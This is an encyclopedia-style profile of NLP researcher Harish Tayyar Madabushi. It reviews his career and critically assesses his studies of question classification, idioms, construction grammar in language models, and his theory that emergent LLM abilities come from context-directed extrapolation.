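# Harish Tayyar Madabushi: research on language models and views on AI risk

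## Who is Harish Tayyar Madabushi, and what path led to Bath?

Harish Tayyar Madabushi is Associate Professor (Senior Lecturer) in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bath in England. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and studies what large language models (LLMs) learn about language and how they come to solve problems. An LLM, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece. Outside the field, he is known mostly for telling the press in 2024 that LLMs pose no existential threat, meaning no danger of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

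That statement is based on his technical account of LLMs, which he calls context-directed extrapolation. On his Bath profile, Tayyar Madabushi says it explains surprising abilities "not as magic or AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but as the extension of statistical patterns in the training data, guided by the context. The profile also says that the work has influenced policy discussions, including the UK AI Safety Summit, though he doesn't explain how.

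After school at Rishi Valley in southern India and a master's degree at the Chennai Mathematical Institute, he founded and ran a social media analytics company based in Singapore. His profile places the company before his doctorate but doesn't include its name or dates. He worked on his doctoral project at the University of Birmingham under Mark Lee and John Barnden from 2014 to 2018, and his thesis followed in May 2019.

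Tayyar Madabushi's next few years are harder to date. On his user page at the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, he describes himself as a research associate at the University of Nottingham with a finished PhD. His project there was on diachronic word embeddings, numerical representations of words that track changes in meaning over time. Two speaker profiles on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, show his later posts. One lists him as a lecturer at Birmingham, beside a talk on a paper from December 2020. The other lists him as a research associate at the University of Sheffield, beside talks for competitions held in 2021 and 2022. None of the three pages dates the post itself, but the talks suggest that he was a lecturer at Birmingham before he worked at Sheffield. He also held an honorary research fellowship at Birmingham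 from 15 March 2021 to 14 March 2024, which fits that order because universities often give such titles to people who have just left the staff.

His profile also doesn't give the date of his move to Bath. He had moved by February 2024, when he began to lead a funded project there, and the Sheffield talks make a date before 2022 unlikely. Many pages still call him a lecturer, including, as of July 2026, the page of Out Of Our Minds, a Birmingham research group he is affiliated with. Bath's own profile already gave the higher title in June 2026, and his employer is the more reliable source for his rank.

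### The thesis: teaching a machine what a question wants

From about 2013, NLP moved to deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn which features of the data matter. As a result, decades of linguistic analysis fell out of use. Tayyar Madabushi (2019) argued in *On the Integration of Conceptual Hierarchies with Deep Learning* that much of this analysis was still worth using, and that systems which used it would be easier to inspect when they went wrong.

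His test case was question classification, the task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" is a person, while the answer to "Where is the prime minister?" is a place. The usual scheme has six broad classes and fifty narrow ones, such as a city, a date or a sum of money. Question words alone aren't enough to identify the class, because almost any question can begin with "what". A program has to find the word that indicates the class and identify what kind of thing that word refers to.

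For the question "What athlete makes the most money from sports merchandise sales?", the program first parses the sentence and picks out "athlete". To identify athletes as people, Tayyar Madabushi used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Starting at "athlete", he moved up the hierarchy until the next step would change the class of the question. A question about a "person" still asks for an individual, but a question about an "organism", one step higher, does not, so he stopped at "person". A single rule then covers every noun below "person", including "fielder" and "wingback".

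WordNet's hierarchy needed manual corrections. It classes people as animals, so the rule for animals had to exclude the whole branch of persons. "Star" had to be added to the set of people, because its most common sense is the astronomical one. Tayyar Madabushi called each resulting set of words a Type and treated it as a stand-in for a human concept. The method expanded 246 hand-picked words into 39,055 rules.

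Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2016) had already published the classifier in *High Accuracy Rule-based Question Classification using Question Syntax and Semantics*. It reached 97.2% accuracy on the standard test of 500 questions, making 14 mistakes, while the best earlier system, a statistical one, had reached 91.6%. As he had hoped, the mistakes were traceable. For example, the program took "What is the speed of light?" for a request for a definition because it recognised "speed of light" as a single name and lacked a rule for the word "the" in front of it. Tayyar Madabushi wrote his rules from a separate set of 5,500 questions and did not look at the test questions while doing so. The score still calls for some caution, because he ran the program on the test set at regular intervals to check progress and could have fitted the rules to it by accident.

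The second half of the thesis combines these hand-made classes with a neural network. The task is answer selection, which means finding the sentences in a list that contain the answer to a given question. In *Integrating Question Classification and Deep Learning for improved Answer Selection*, Tayyar Madabushi, Lee and Barnden (2018) changed the input to an existing sentence-ranking network but kept its design.

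Suppose the question is who wrote *The Iron Lady*, a biography of Margaret Thatcher. The classifier identifies the answer as a person, and a second program marks every person named in the candidate sentences. It excludes Thatcher, whose name is already in the question. If one of the remaining names appears more than twice as often as the next most common across all the candidates, the program treats it as the likely answer. Here that name is Young, for Hugo Young, the author. The program then replaces "Young" in each sentence with an invented word that marks the likely answer, and adds the same word to the end of the question. The network learns how to use this word during training.

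Adding the markers raised the network's score from 0.771 to 0.865 on the cleaned-up version of the standard test. The score is mean average precision, the usual measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts the right sentences near the top of its list. Since the network and the training questions were the same in both runs, the comparison is good evidence that the linguistic information caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain, because 0.865 was the best result from several set-ups and one of the others did badly, which Tayyar Madabushi attributed to overfitting.

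In August 2018 the University of Birmingham announced the result as a method of question answering "believed to be the most accurate in the world". That description was generous, because the system only chose sentences from a list that someone else had supplied. The university also praised an "innovative learning generalisation method" called ArCH-Learning, which is the climb through WordNet described above. Tayyar Madabushi says in his thesis that a person did this by hand.

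The claim was fair for this one benchmark, though. In ACL's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, a running table of published scores, the nearest rival from 2018 or before scores 0.838 on the cleaned-up test and ties with the Birmingham system on a second measure. The cleaned-up test has only 68 questions, so the Birmingham system's lead of 0.027 is equivalent to raising fewer than two questions from a zero score to a perfect one. The lead was 0.056 on the other, somewhat larger version of the test. Tayyar Madabushi wrote that the dataset was small and that research should move on to others.

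In his thesis, Tayyar Madabushi suspected that gains from deep learning were levelling off, because results on answer selection had not improved for almost two years before his own. In 2019 a system built on BERT, a Google language model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, beat his record with a score of 0.914 on the same test. Another system, built on BERT's successor RoBERTa, reached 0.943. His data did show a plateau, but it was limited to one generation of networks.

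He was working with the new models by 2019. *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (Xu, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), which he co-authored, describes a question classifier that used BERT. By the end of 2020 he was leading work on what BERT had learned about grammatical constructions, and he turned to idioms soon after. He had used linguistics in his thesis to supply what neural networks lacked, but now he used it mostly to find out what they had learned.

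### Speech, medicine and reading levels

He has also worked on practical uses of language technology. From February 2024 to March 2025 he led Wyser, a project to reduce bias in speech recognition, funded by Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency. When public services rely on software that mishears regional accents, the people who depend most on those services suffer most from the errors.

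During the project, Melissa Torgbi, Andrew Clayman, Jordan Speight and Tayyar Madabushi collected new speech data from public services and tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on two Scottish accents. They report in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) that it got more words wrong on these recordings than on a standard comparison set. Further training on recordings with one accent improved its performance on that accent, and the improvement also seemed to carry over to the other region. This matters in practice because collecting a training set for every town in Britain would be unrealistic.

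In February 2026, M. D. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi published a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on making clinical guidelines easier to understand. They built and evaluated a pipeline (a chain of processing steps) based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model then almost three years old.

In a longer collaboration, Tayyar Madabushi and Joseph Marvin Imperial have worked on texts that have to suit a particular reader. Teachers of English often use the Common European Framework of Reference, a scale of language ability that runs from beginner to near-native. An LLM asked for a story at a given level often misses that level. In *Standardize* (2024), Imperial, Gail Forey and Tayyar Madabushi added information from experts' written standards to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Accuracy at hitting the target level rose by between 45% and 100%, depending on the model.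 Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi later joined a large group that gathered 505,807 texts in 13 languages, each with a level on the European scale, so that others could train and test such systems.

They also helped run a shared task in 2025, a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Twenty teams tried to simplify English texts to a set level, most of them with LLMs. The systems generally did well, but controlling the level reliably often took several rounds of revision. The organisers noticed that the automatic scores were nearing the maximum, so the competition was becoming a poor way to tell good systems apart.

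### Four terms for what follows

*Standardize* uses the prompt to change how an LLM does a task, without further training. Most of Tayyar Madabushi's later argument depends on how prompts have this effect.

A base model is an LLM trained only to predict the next word, which prepares it only to continue text. When prompted with only a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions of the same sort, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

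In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set during training. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) illustrate it in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Both completed sums are one too high, so the rule that fits them is a + b + 1, which gives 12 for the last sum instead of the usual 11. The prompt doesn't state this rule, so the model has to infer it from the two examples. Bonial and colleagues tried the prompt on the base version of LLaMA 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and it answered 12.

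Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. After it, a model can respond to a plain request, such as "Summarise this letter", without any examples. The chatbots that most people use have been tuned this way. Results for a base model, which hasn't had this training, may not hold for a tuned one, or the other way round.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The definition is based on comparing test results at different sizes and doesn't specify why they differ. A model might pass a test at a certain size because it has begun to reason, or because it has become good enough at following examples and instructions to use what it already had.

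## What has the work on idioms and constructions found?

Construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, describes a language as a stock of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. They range from frozen phrases to abstract sentence patterns made up entirely of empty slots. In "I can't knit a scarf, let alone sew a quilt", the construction is the fixed phrase "let alone", which signals that quilts are harder than scarves, although neither "let" nor "alone" refers to difficulty. In "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", the construction is a general pattern in which someone acts on a thing and the thing ends up somewhere else. English speakers know this pattern, so they see at once that the foam moved, even though people don't normally sneeze things anywhere.

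Constructions make a good test for language models because people can fill their slots with almost anything. Someone who hears "She crutched him the ball" understands that he got the ball and that a crutch was involved, probably without ever having heard "crutch" used as a verb. To understand the sentence, a model must have learned the pattern, not just stored frequent strings of words. Idioms pose a related problem because the model has to recognize when a phrase's meaning isn't literal, as when "night owl" refers to a person who stays up late.

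### What BERT had picked up

Tayyar Madabushi started with BERT, which learned from ordinary text by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. In *CxGBERT* (2020), Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues including Dagmar Divjak and Petar Milin asked whether this training had also taught BERT constructions. They sorted millions of Wikipedia sentences using about 22,000 patterns that an algorithm had extracted from text. One pattern is a personal pronoun followed by "didn't", a verb and "how", as in "She didn't understand how".

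They then trained BERT to judge whether two sentences shared a construction. After 500 training examples, it was right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those examples were too few to cover each construction even once, so BERT must have learned most of what it needed during its original training. A simpler network that started from ready-made word vectors reached only 62%, even with the full training set.

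BERT's accuracy varied widely with how common the pattern was. It scored 89% on patterns that occurred in at most 50 sentences, but 55%, barely better than guessing, on those that occurred in more than 10,000. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues noticed that many of the common patterns, such as a preposition followed by "his", were so general that a linguist might not call them constructions. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) likewise argues that it is hard to generalise from BERT's scores on the list because no linguist had verified it.

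The other half of the study is less convincing. The researchers trained fresh copies of BERT on the same sentences, grouped either by Wikipedia article or by construction. They reasoned that if ordinary training left constructions out, grouping by construction should make a clear difference. It made little difference for the rarer patterns, so they concluded that BERT already had information about constructions. But the two kinds of grouping could teach different things and happen to help equally. For the most common patterns, the copy trained on sentences grouped by construction did worse on every task.

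BERT also did much worse, at 69%, when the researchers froze its weights and trained only a small network on top of its output, which suggested that the knowledge was in its inner layers. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) supports that part of the result. It reports that four abstract sentence patterns form clearly separate clusters in the middle layers, mainly three to seven. This is good evidence that BERT distinguishes the patterns, but not that it makes the right inferences from them.

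Native speakers choose between "a", "the" and no article without thinking, but linguists struggle to write rules that predict the choice. Tayyar Madabushi, Divjak and Milin (2022), in *Abstraction not Memory*, took 2,383 passages from the British National Corpus, blanked out one article in each, and had five people guess what was missing. A large version of BERT, after training on 150,000 examples from the same corpus, matched the original text better than the people did. For "the", its correlation with the original was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for four of the five people taken together.

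Unlike the people, BERT had been trained on this corpus, so its win is less surprising than it sounds. Its lead was largest where the right answer was no article, but a program had marked those gaps using fixed rules, which a network can easily learn.

The title's claim depends on the cases where all four annotators agreed. There, BERT sided with them more than with the original text, even though it had trained on the corpus. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT has a general grasp of articles rather than a memory of the text. The result is evidence against rote recall, but any good predictor of the most likely article would behave the same way, because when annotators are unanimous, one article is usually much more likely than the others. A fifth annotator, kept apart as a control, provides a better comparison. For "the", this person's choices correlated at 0.488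 with BERT's and at 0.490 with the other four annotators', so on this measure BERT predicted a native speaker's choices about as well as other native speakers did.

### Idioms at Sheffield

Idioms were harder for BERT and similar models. Tayyar Madabushi studied idioms at Sheffield with Aline Villavicencio's group. Earlier datasets with full sentences mostly used phrases that were always idiomatic or always literal, so a model could succeed by learning one label for each phrase. In *AStitchInLanguageModels*, Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2021) collected phrases that can be either. For example, "gold mine" can refer to search data that is valuable to marketers, an actual mine, or a restaurant called the Gold Mine. The dataset has 4,558 English examples and 1,872 Portuguese ones.

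Models were much better at telling idiomatic from literal uses of a phrase when they had seen that phrase in training examples. On English phrases absent from its training examples, the best model had an F1 score of 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With a handful of labelled examples of each phrase, it reached 0.97. The gap was much wider in Portuguese, where the score rose from about 0.6 to 0.94.

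Representing what an idiom means was harder. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues checked whether a model treated a sentence containing an idiom as equivalent to the same sentence with a plain paraphrase. On the English idioms, the correlation between BERT's similarity scores and the correct ones was only 0.22. They then gave each phrase a single new token, which stopped BERT from building its meaning from the separate words. That alone raised the correlation to 0.40, although the new tokens started out random and BERT had read no extra text to learn them from. Direct training on idioms raised it to about 0.63, still well below the roughly 0.9 that models reached on ordinary sentences.

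The group turned this work into a competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks on meaning in language. *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) added Galician and a new test set with more phrases in all three languages. The enlarged dataset had 8,683 entries, and 25 teams took part. One subtask was to label uses of a phrase as idiomatic or literal. The other was the paraphrase test, in which a system had to treat "I initially feared that taking it would make me a guinea pig" as equivalent to the version with "test subject", and rate both as equally similar to a version with just "pig".

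On the labelling subtask, the winners scored 0.89 for unseen idioms and 0.94 when they had at most one idiomatic and one literal example of each. The organisers' BERT system scored 0.65 and 0.86. Methods that worked in one setting tended to fail in the other, and the team that came second with examples finished near the bottom without them. The organisers compare this to the difference between sensing that an unfamiliar phrase is an idiom and recalling one you know. Methods based on linguistic theory, an approach Tayyar Madabushi had defended in his thesis, came third in both settings.

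On the paraphrase subtask, no team's correlation exceeded 0.43 for sentences with idioms, while the highest for ordinary sentences was 0.89. These results are now dated because they describe BERT and other models of its generation.

Tayyar Madabushi continued to help run such competitions. The ACL's publication page, *Harish Tayyar Madabushi*, lists him as a co-editor of the SemEval proceedings for 2023 and 2024 and as an organiser of TSAR 2025, the contest on simplifying texts to a set reading level.

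### Hammered metal and fresh apples

His main partner in later linguistic work has been Claire Bonial of the US Army Research Laboratory. They edited the proceedings of the first workshop on construction grammars and NLP in 2023, and then built better test material than the machine-made list behind *CxGBERT*. *A Construction Grammar Corpus of Varying Schematicity* (Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) describes their CoGS corpus, which has about 500 real sentences covering ten hand-picked constructions, from "let alone" to patterns with no fixed words. Even the largest models they tried recognised only the constructions with more fixed words, and did not identify what sentences with a purely abstract pattern had in common.

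That tests grammatical analysis, however, and many fluent speakers would fail it too. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, including Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi, tested understanding instead in *Beyond Memorization* (2025). They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "He hammered the metal flat" implies that the hammering made the metal flat. The first experiment had 435 items of this sort for eight common constructions, often with unusual words in the slots, as in "I brushed my hair smooth".

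The second experiment used 99 items with look-alikes. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same grammatical form as the sentence about the metal, but buying apples doesn't make them fresh. Linguists call the sentence about the metal resultative and the one about the apples depictive. A model that relies on form alone will confuse them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

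| | Common constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1-preview | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 59 | 38 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 74 | 52 |
| Humans | 90 | 83 |

The best models matched people on the common constructions but fell far behind them on the look-alikes, which they seemed to mistake for the common ones. For instance, GPT-4o answered that the depictive "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts the statement that the apples were fresh before the purchase, as one would expect if it had read the sentence as a resultative. Scivetti and colleagues attribute this to frequency. The resultative is common and has a typical verb, "make", whereas the depictive can take almost any verb, so models have no typical example to learn from.

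The gap is more trustworthy than the exact human scores. Those scores measure agreement among the paper's own authors, who revised the items in the first experiment until they agreed on 90% of them, so ordinary readers might do worse. In a statistical check, the evidence of a drop was overwhelming for GPT-4o and o1-preview but weak for people, so the small size of the second set doesn't explain the result.

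Scivetti and colleagues go further and call the confusion a failure of causal reasoning, with implications for AI safety. This overstates the result, because the items test how a model reads a sentence. A model could misread this one and still have plenty of correct information about shopping and fruit.

Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tried to fix the problem with training in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*. They generated ConTest-NLI, a large set of practice items for the same eight common constructions, and trained two small models on it. On the common constructions, a Llama model improved from 57% to 66% and a Mistral model from 49% to 63%. On the look-alikes, Llama rose from 33%, the level of guessing, to 39%, and Mistral gained one percentage point.

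The paper's headline result is that GPT-4o's score fell from 88% on natural data to 64% on adversarial data (items designed to mislead). Both figures come from the two datasets in *Beyond Memorization*, not from ConTest-NLI, so they repeat the earlier finding without testing it on new material. The earlier paper gave GPT-4o 58% rather than 64% on the look-alikes, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

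Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and don't acquire meanings that transfer between constructions, but their design supports only a weaker conclusion. The practice items included resultatives but no depictives, so the training may even have strengthened the habit behind the mistakes. Many items were also too easy, because the entailed sentence almost repeated the premise.

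### How much abstraction is that?

The larger models could apply a familiar pattern to unusual verbs, which takes some abstraction, but they also applied it where the words should have ruled it out, and so read depictives as resultatives. Like a child who says "goed" after learning the past-tense rule but not where it stops, they were overextending a pattern rather than only repeating what they had seen. *CxMP*, an independent test of nine construction types by Oba and Sugawara, found similarly mixed results. Models learned what is grammatical earlier than what constructions mean, and even large ones had a limited understanding of some types.

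*Beyond Memorization* tested no model newer than September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also don't show a fixed limit on performance. Scivetti and colleagues suspect that more web text could reinforce the error and that the models' architecture may be the cause. But in their results, the larger Llama beat the smaller one on the look-alikes by 14 points, and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 by 32. Only o1-preview, which they ran on only part of the test because of its cost, didn't fit this trend.

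The prompt also affected the results. Including three examples of common constructions raised GPT-4o's score on other sentences of that kind from 88% to 96%, and the larger Llama's from 74% to 91%. In *From Form to Function*, Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues (2025) tested two models on CoGS-NLI, a further set of 1,500 inference items they built. The best combination of model and prompt scored 94% with examples of the target constructions, while general inference examples made the results worse. The researchers caution against treating the 94% score as proof of deep understanding.

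Examples hardly helped GPT-4o on the look-alikes. But the researchers took those examples from the common constructions or from a general dataset, never from the look-alikes, so the experiments don't show whether a single well-chosen depictive would have corrected the models' errors.

A test with an invented idiom suggests that it might have. Bonial and colleagues report that models given one example defining "winking at pringles" as "to indulge in frivolity" could interpret the phrase in new sentences and reason about it. Because the phrase was invented, the models can't have been reciting its meaning from their training data. But the prompt supplied the meaning, whereas a reader of the apple sentence has to work out unaided which pattern applies. Tayyar Madabushi's theory of context-directed extrapolation is meant to explain why one line in a prompt can make so much difference.

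## How does Tayyar Madabushi explain what language models can do?

Tayyar Madabushi argues that an LLM solves a task by extending patterns from its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns it uses. He gathered much of the evidence with the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Iryna Gurevych founded the lab in 2009 and heads it. Her TU Darmstadt staff page lists AI safety, LLMs and NLP for mental health among her research topics.

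### Emergent abilities and the 2024 study

As LLMs grow, they usually get better at predicting text at a steady rate, which researchers can forecast from smaller models, but performance on individual tasks doesn't always follow this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers only in versions with at least 13 billion weights. On a test of word meaning in context, even the largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion weights without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Wei and colleagues asked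 whether further growth would bring more abilities that nobody had predicted.

Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva, Rachneet Sachdeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych proposed a less dramatic explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024). They ran about 1,000 experiments. These covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested Hindu knowledge, which a model can recall from memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires only a sense of linguistic form.

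Base models could solve more of the tasks when given examples. Bonial and colleagues report that the tasks they solved this way overlapped heavily with those that instruction-tuned models could solve without examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergent abilities come from in-context learning (ICL), memory and linguistic knowledge. In their view, instruction tuning lets a model use ICL without being shown examples, and ICL gets stronger as models get larger, until it is strong enough for a given task.

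Lu and colleagues disagree with Wei and colleagues partly about what to count as an ability. Wei and colleagues took many of their cases from prompts that contained examples, so they counted addition after two worked sums as a separate ability. Lu and colleagues attribute it to ICL. If Lu and colleagues are right, many surprising abilities have one cause, which would make them easier to understand. That would still leave open what a stronger form of ICL will make possible. The overlap between the two sets of tasks is also weak evidence of a common cause, because any two models will tend to solve the easier tasks.

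### What instruction tuning adds

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared base and tuned models more directly by doing the tuning themselves. They instruction-tuned 90 models from the base versions of LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). Each tuned model had the same original training as its base version, so any difference between them had to come from the tuning.

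They compared five settings. In the first, a control, the base model got a question with no examples. In the second, it also got real examples from the task's training data. The third used a model tuned with a Google recipe called FLAN, which got only the question. The fourth used SampleGen, a model that had learned to write two examples of the task before answering. In the fifth, they gave SampleGen's examples to the base model. If the base model succeeds with these examples, it could already solve the task and only needed to know what the task was.

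The table shows average scores for LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights on six of the 21 tasks, as percentages.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | Base, SampleGen's examples | FLAN-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 25 | 1 | 58 | 52 | 51 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33 | 37 | 64 | 54 | 61 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 19 | 29 | 21 | 27 |
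| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 50 | 52 | 51 | 48 | 62 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 33 | 34 | 37 | 36 | 81 |

The maths result fits the theory best. The base model's score rose from 1% to 52% with examples that its tuned version had written, which was about the same as the FLAN model's score. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected form of the answer, since 1% is far below what guessing would score.

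Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models can solve only tasks that base models can solve when given examples. This holds for the six tasks furthest from the tuning data, where the base model with real examples slightly beat FLAN every time. QNLI is an exception. FLAN did better than guessing on it and the base model did not, even though FLAN had trained only on related tasks. On SNLI, which was in its training data, FLAN scored more than twice as high as the base model. So tuning can add abilities on tasks close to the tuning data, and the paper allows for this by naming that data as a second influence on performance.

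The main argument depends on Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the tasks in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found significant correlations between the tuned and base versions of all three models. They show these in charts, but give exact figures for a smaller experiment on inference tasks. FLAN's scores correlated at 0.78 with SampleGen's and at 0.71 with those of the base model using SampleGen's examples. SampleGen's scores correlated at only 0.36 with those of the base model using these examples, which isn't significant, although the theory suggests they should match closely. The researchers attribute this to the small number of tasks.

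Even a high correlation wouldn't show that two models work the same way. Two pupils who learned arithmetic by different methods will both find long division harder than addition. A better test is whether a tuned model resembles its own base model more than an unrelated one. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its published scores allow it. Across the 21 tasks, the FLAN-tuned LLaMA-2's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with those of its own base model given real examples, and about 0.65 with those of Mistral's base model, which a different company built.

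This near-tie suggests that the correlation mostly reflects how hard the tasks are and how they are scored, rather than a limit that a tuned model inherits from its base. Scoring matters because, for instance, every model gets low marks on translation. Even the base model's scores without examples, when it was mostly guessing, correlate with the tuned model's at about 0.46. Tayyar Madabushi could reply that both companies trained on similar web text, so their models have similar priors. The experiment can't test this because the training data isn't public.

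The controls are also less decisive than the paper suggests. In one, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the prompt for the social questions in six increasingly convoluted ways. They reasoned that if tuned models didn't deteriorate like base models, the two might work differently. With the most convoluted wording, FLAN fell from 61% to 53%, while the base model with examples fell from 64% to 48%. The researchers still describe this as a continued correlation. Translating the prompt into Scottish Gaelic reduced every model to guessing, so that version couldn't reveal a difference.

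Another control varied the tuning tasks and tested models on MNLI, an inference task similar to SNLI. A model tuned only on text generation scored 38%. Adding language-understanding tasks raised this to 51%, adding a related inference task to 56%, and adding MNLI instead to 65%. The overall trend of higher scores with training tasks closer to MNLI wasn't statistically significant. The researchers left Mistral out because stray text and emojis in its answers interfered with the scoring. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some test questions during their original training.

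### Common and rare tokens

If LLMs depend on priors, then ICL should vary with what was common in the training data. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), including Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. They used sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models had almost certainly never seen. In one version, the prompt contained ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first ten again, and the model had to produce the target. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights was right more than 98% of the time, so these models can't have been reciting memorised text.

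The models were less accurate with rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated a token's rarity from its place in the model's vocabulary list, where common tokens tend to come first. The correlation between place and accuracy was −0.70 for a model with 1.4 billion weights and −0.76 for one with 12 billion. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, but stopped narrowing after about 20,000 of the 143,000 steps. A copying program would treat all tokens alike. It would also reliably pick the second of four random words after seeing examples, but the largest Pythia model did so only 22% of the time, compared with 90% for the last word.

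Niu and colleagues conclude that ICL is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it is given. Their study supports Tayyar Madabushi more directly than the tuning study does, because it varies something tied to the training data and finds an effect. But the correlation measures how regular the decline is, not how large. A model could also have a sound copying procedure and still make errors on tokens that were rare in its training data and that it represents poorly. Niu and colleagues think that scaling alone won't close the gap, but they base this on models with at most 12 billion weights.

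They also found that how suddenly an ability appears can depend on the task. Copying appeared abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000 of training, whereas performance at translating single words from examples improved gradually and followed a simple curve as model size increased.

### Between parroting and reasoning

Bonial and colleagues brought these findings together in a May 2025 paper, which they revised in October 2026. They define context-directed extrapolation as solving a task by extending priors from training, with the context determining which priors apply. The examples in the prompt select the priors in a base model, while the instruction alone can do so in a tuned model. The account covers text-only LLMs, not agents or models that use tools.

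Bonial and colleagues set their explanation against two other views. One comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that the models only produce likely sequences of words. Bonial and colleagues answer with the invented idiom and with tests where researchers swapped the labels in a prompt. A model can follow the new scheme when a prompt labels good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", or uses "Foo" and "Bar" instead, which it couldn't do just by continuing familiar text.

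Bonial and colleagues concede in an appendix to the paper that the two views are indistinguishable for base models, because a prompt full of examples can make the right answer the most likely continuation. The views then differ only on tuned models, which Bonial and colleagues think treat an instruction as a description of a task rather than as text to continue. A defender of the parrot view could reply that tuning only changes which continuation is most likely.

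The other view is that LLMs have developed advanced reasoning. Bonial and colleagues describe what LLMs lack using three levels from a scheme that educators use to classify learning. A student at the Remember level can recall what a verb is, and one at the Understand level can explain verbs and recognise familiar ones. The Apply level is more like the work of a linguist who has to work out the parts of speech in an unknown language. Bonial and colleagues think that LLMs reach Understand but not Apply. They argue that when a prompt contains examples, the person who chose them has already done the hard part by finding the pattern that matters.

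Their evidence includes tests that change a familiar rule, such as arithmetic in base 9, where models do worse than in ordinary arithmetic. They also cite a test that asks whether someone in a story has made a faux pas, for instance by saying they dislike apple pie to a host who has baked one. In a 2023 study, the best models scored 0.4 on this test, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Those models were versions of Flan-T5, so their scores are poor evidence about LLMs in 2026.

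The theory comes with two predictions. The first is that prompt changes that keep the task's meaning will affect the results more than changes that keep the surface form but disrupt the cue for selecting a prior. As worded, this seems backwards, because if the cue selects the prior, disrupting it should do more damage. The second is that when the relevant priors are weak, results on Apply-level tests will vary widely even if the model does well at the lower levels. Bonial and colleagues consider both predictions confirmed, but they rely on cases they had already used to argue for the theory, not on new experiments.

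They also write that "our account is incomplete" if a model keeps up Apply-level performance when the test rules out help from training priors. This would be difficult to show, because nobody can search all the training data of most commercial models, and a critic can nearly always suggest some related pattern that might have been in it. They say that a test can't demonstrate Apply if context-guided extrapolation could explain the success, which comes close to making the theory true by definition. The revised paper widens the theory further by including priors that a model acquires in later training. If any kind of training can supply a prior, the theory gives little indication of what a future LLM will be unable to do.

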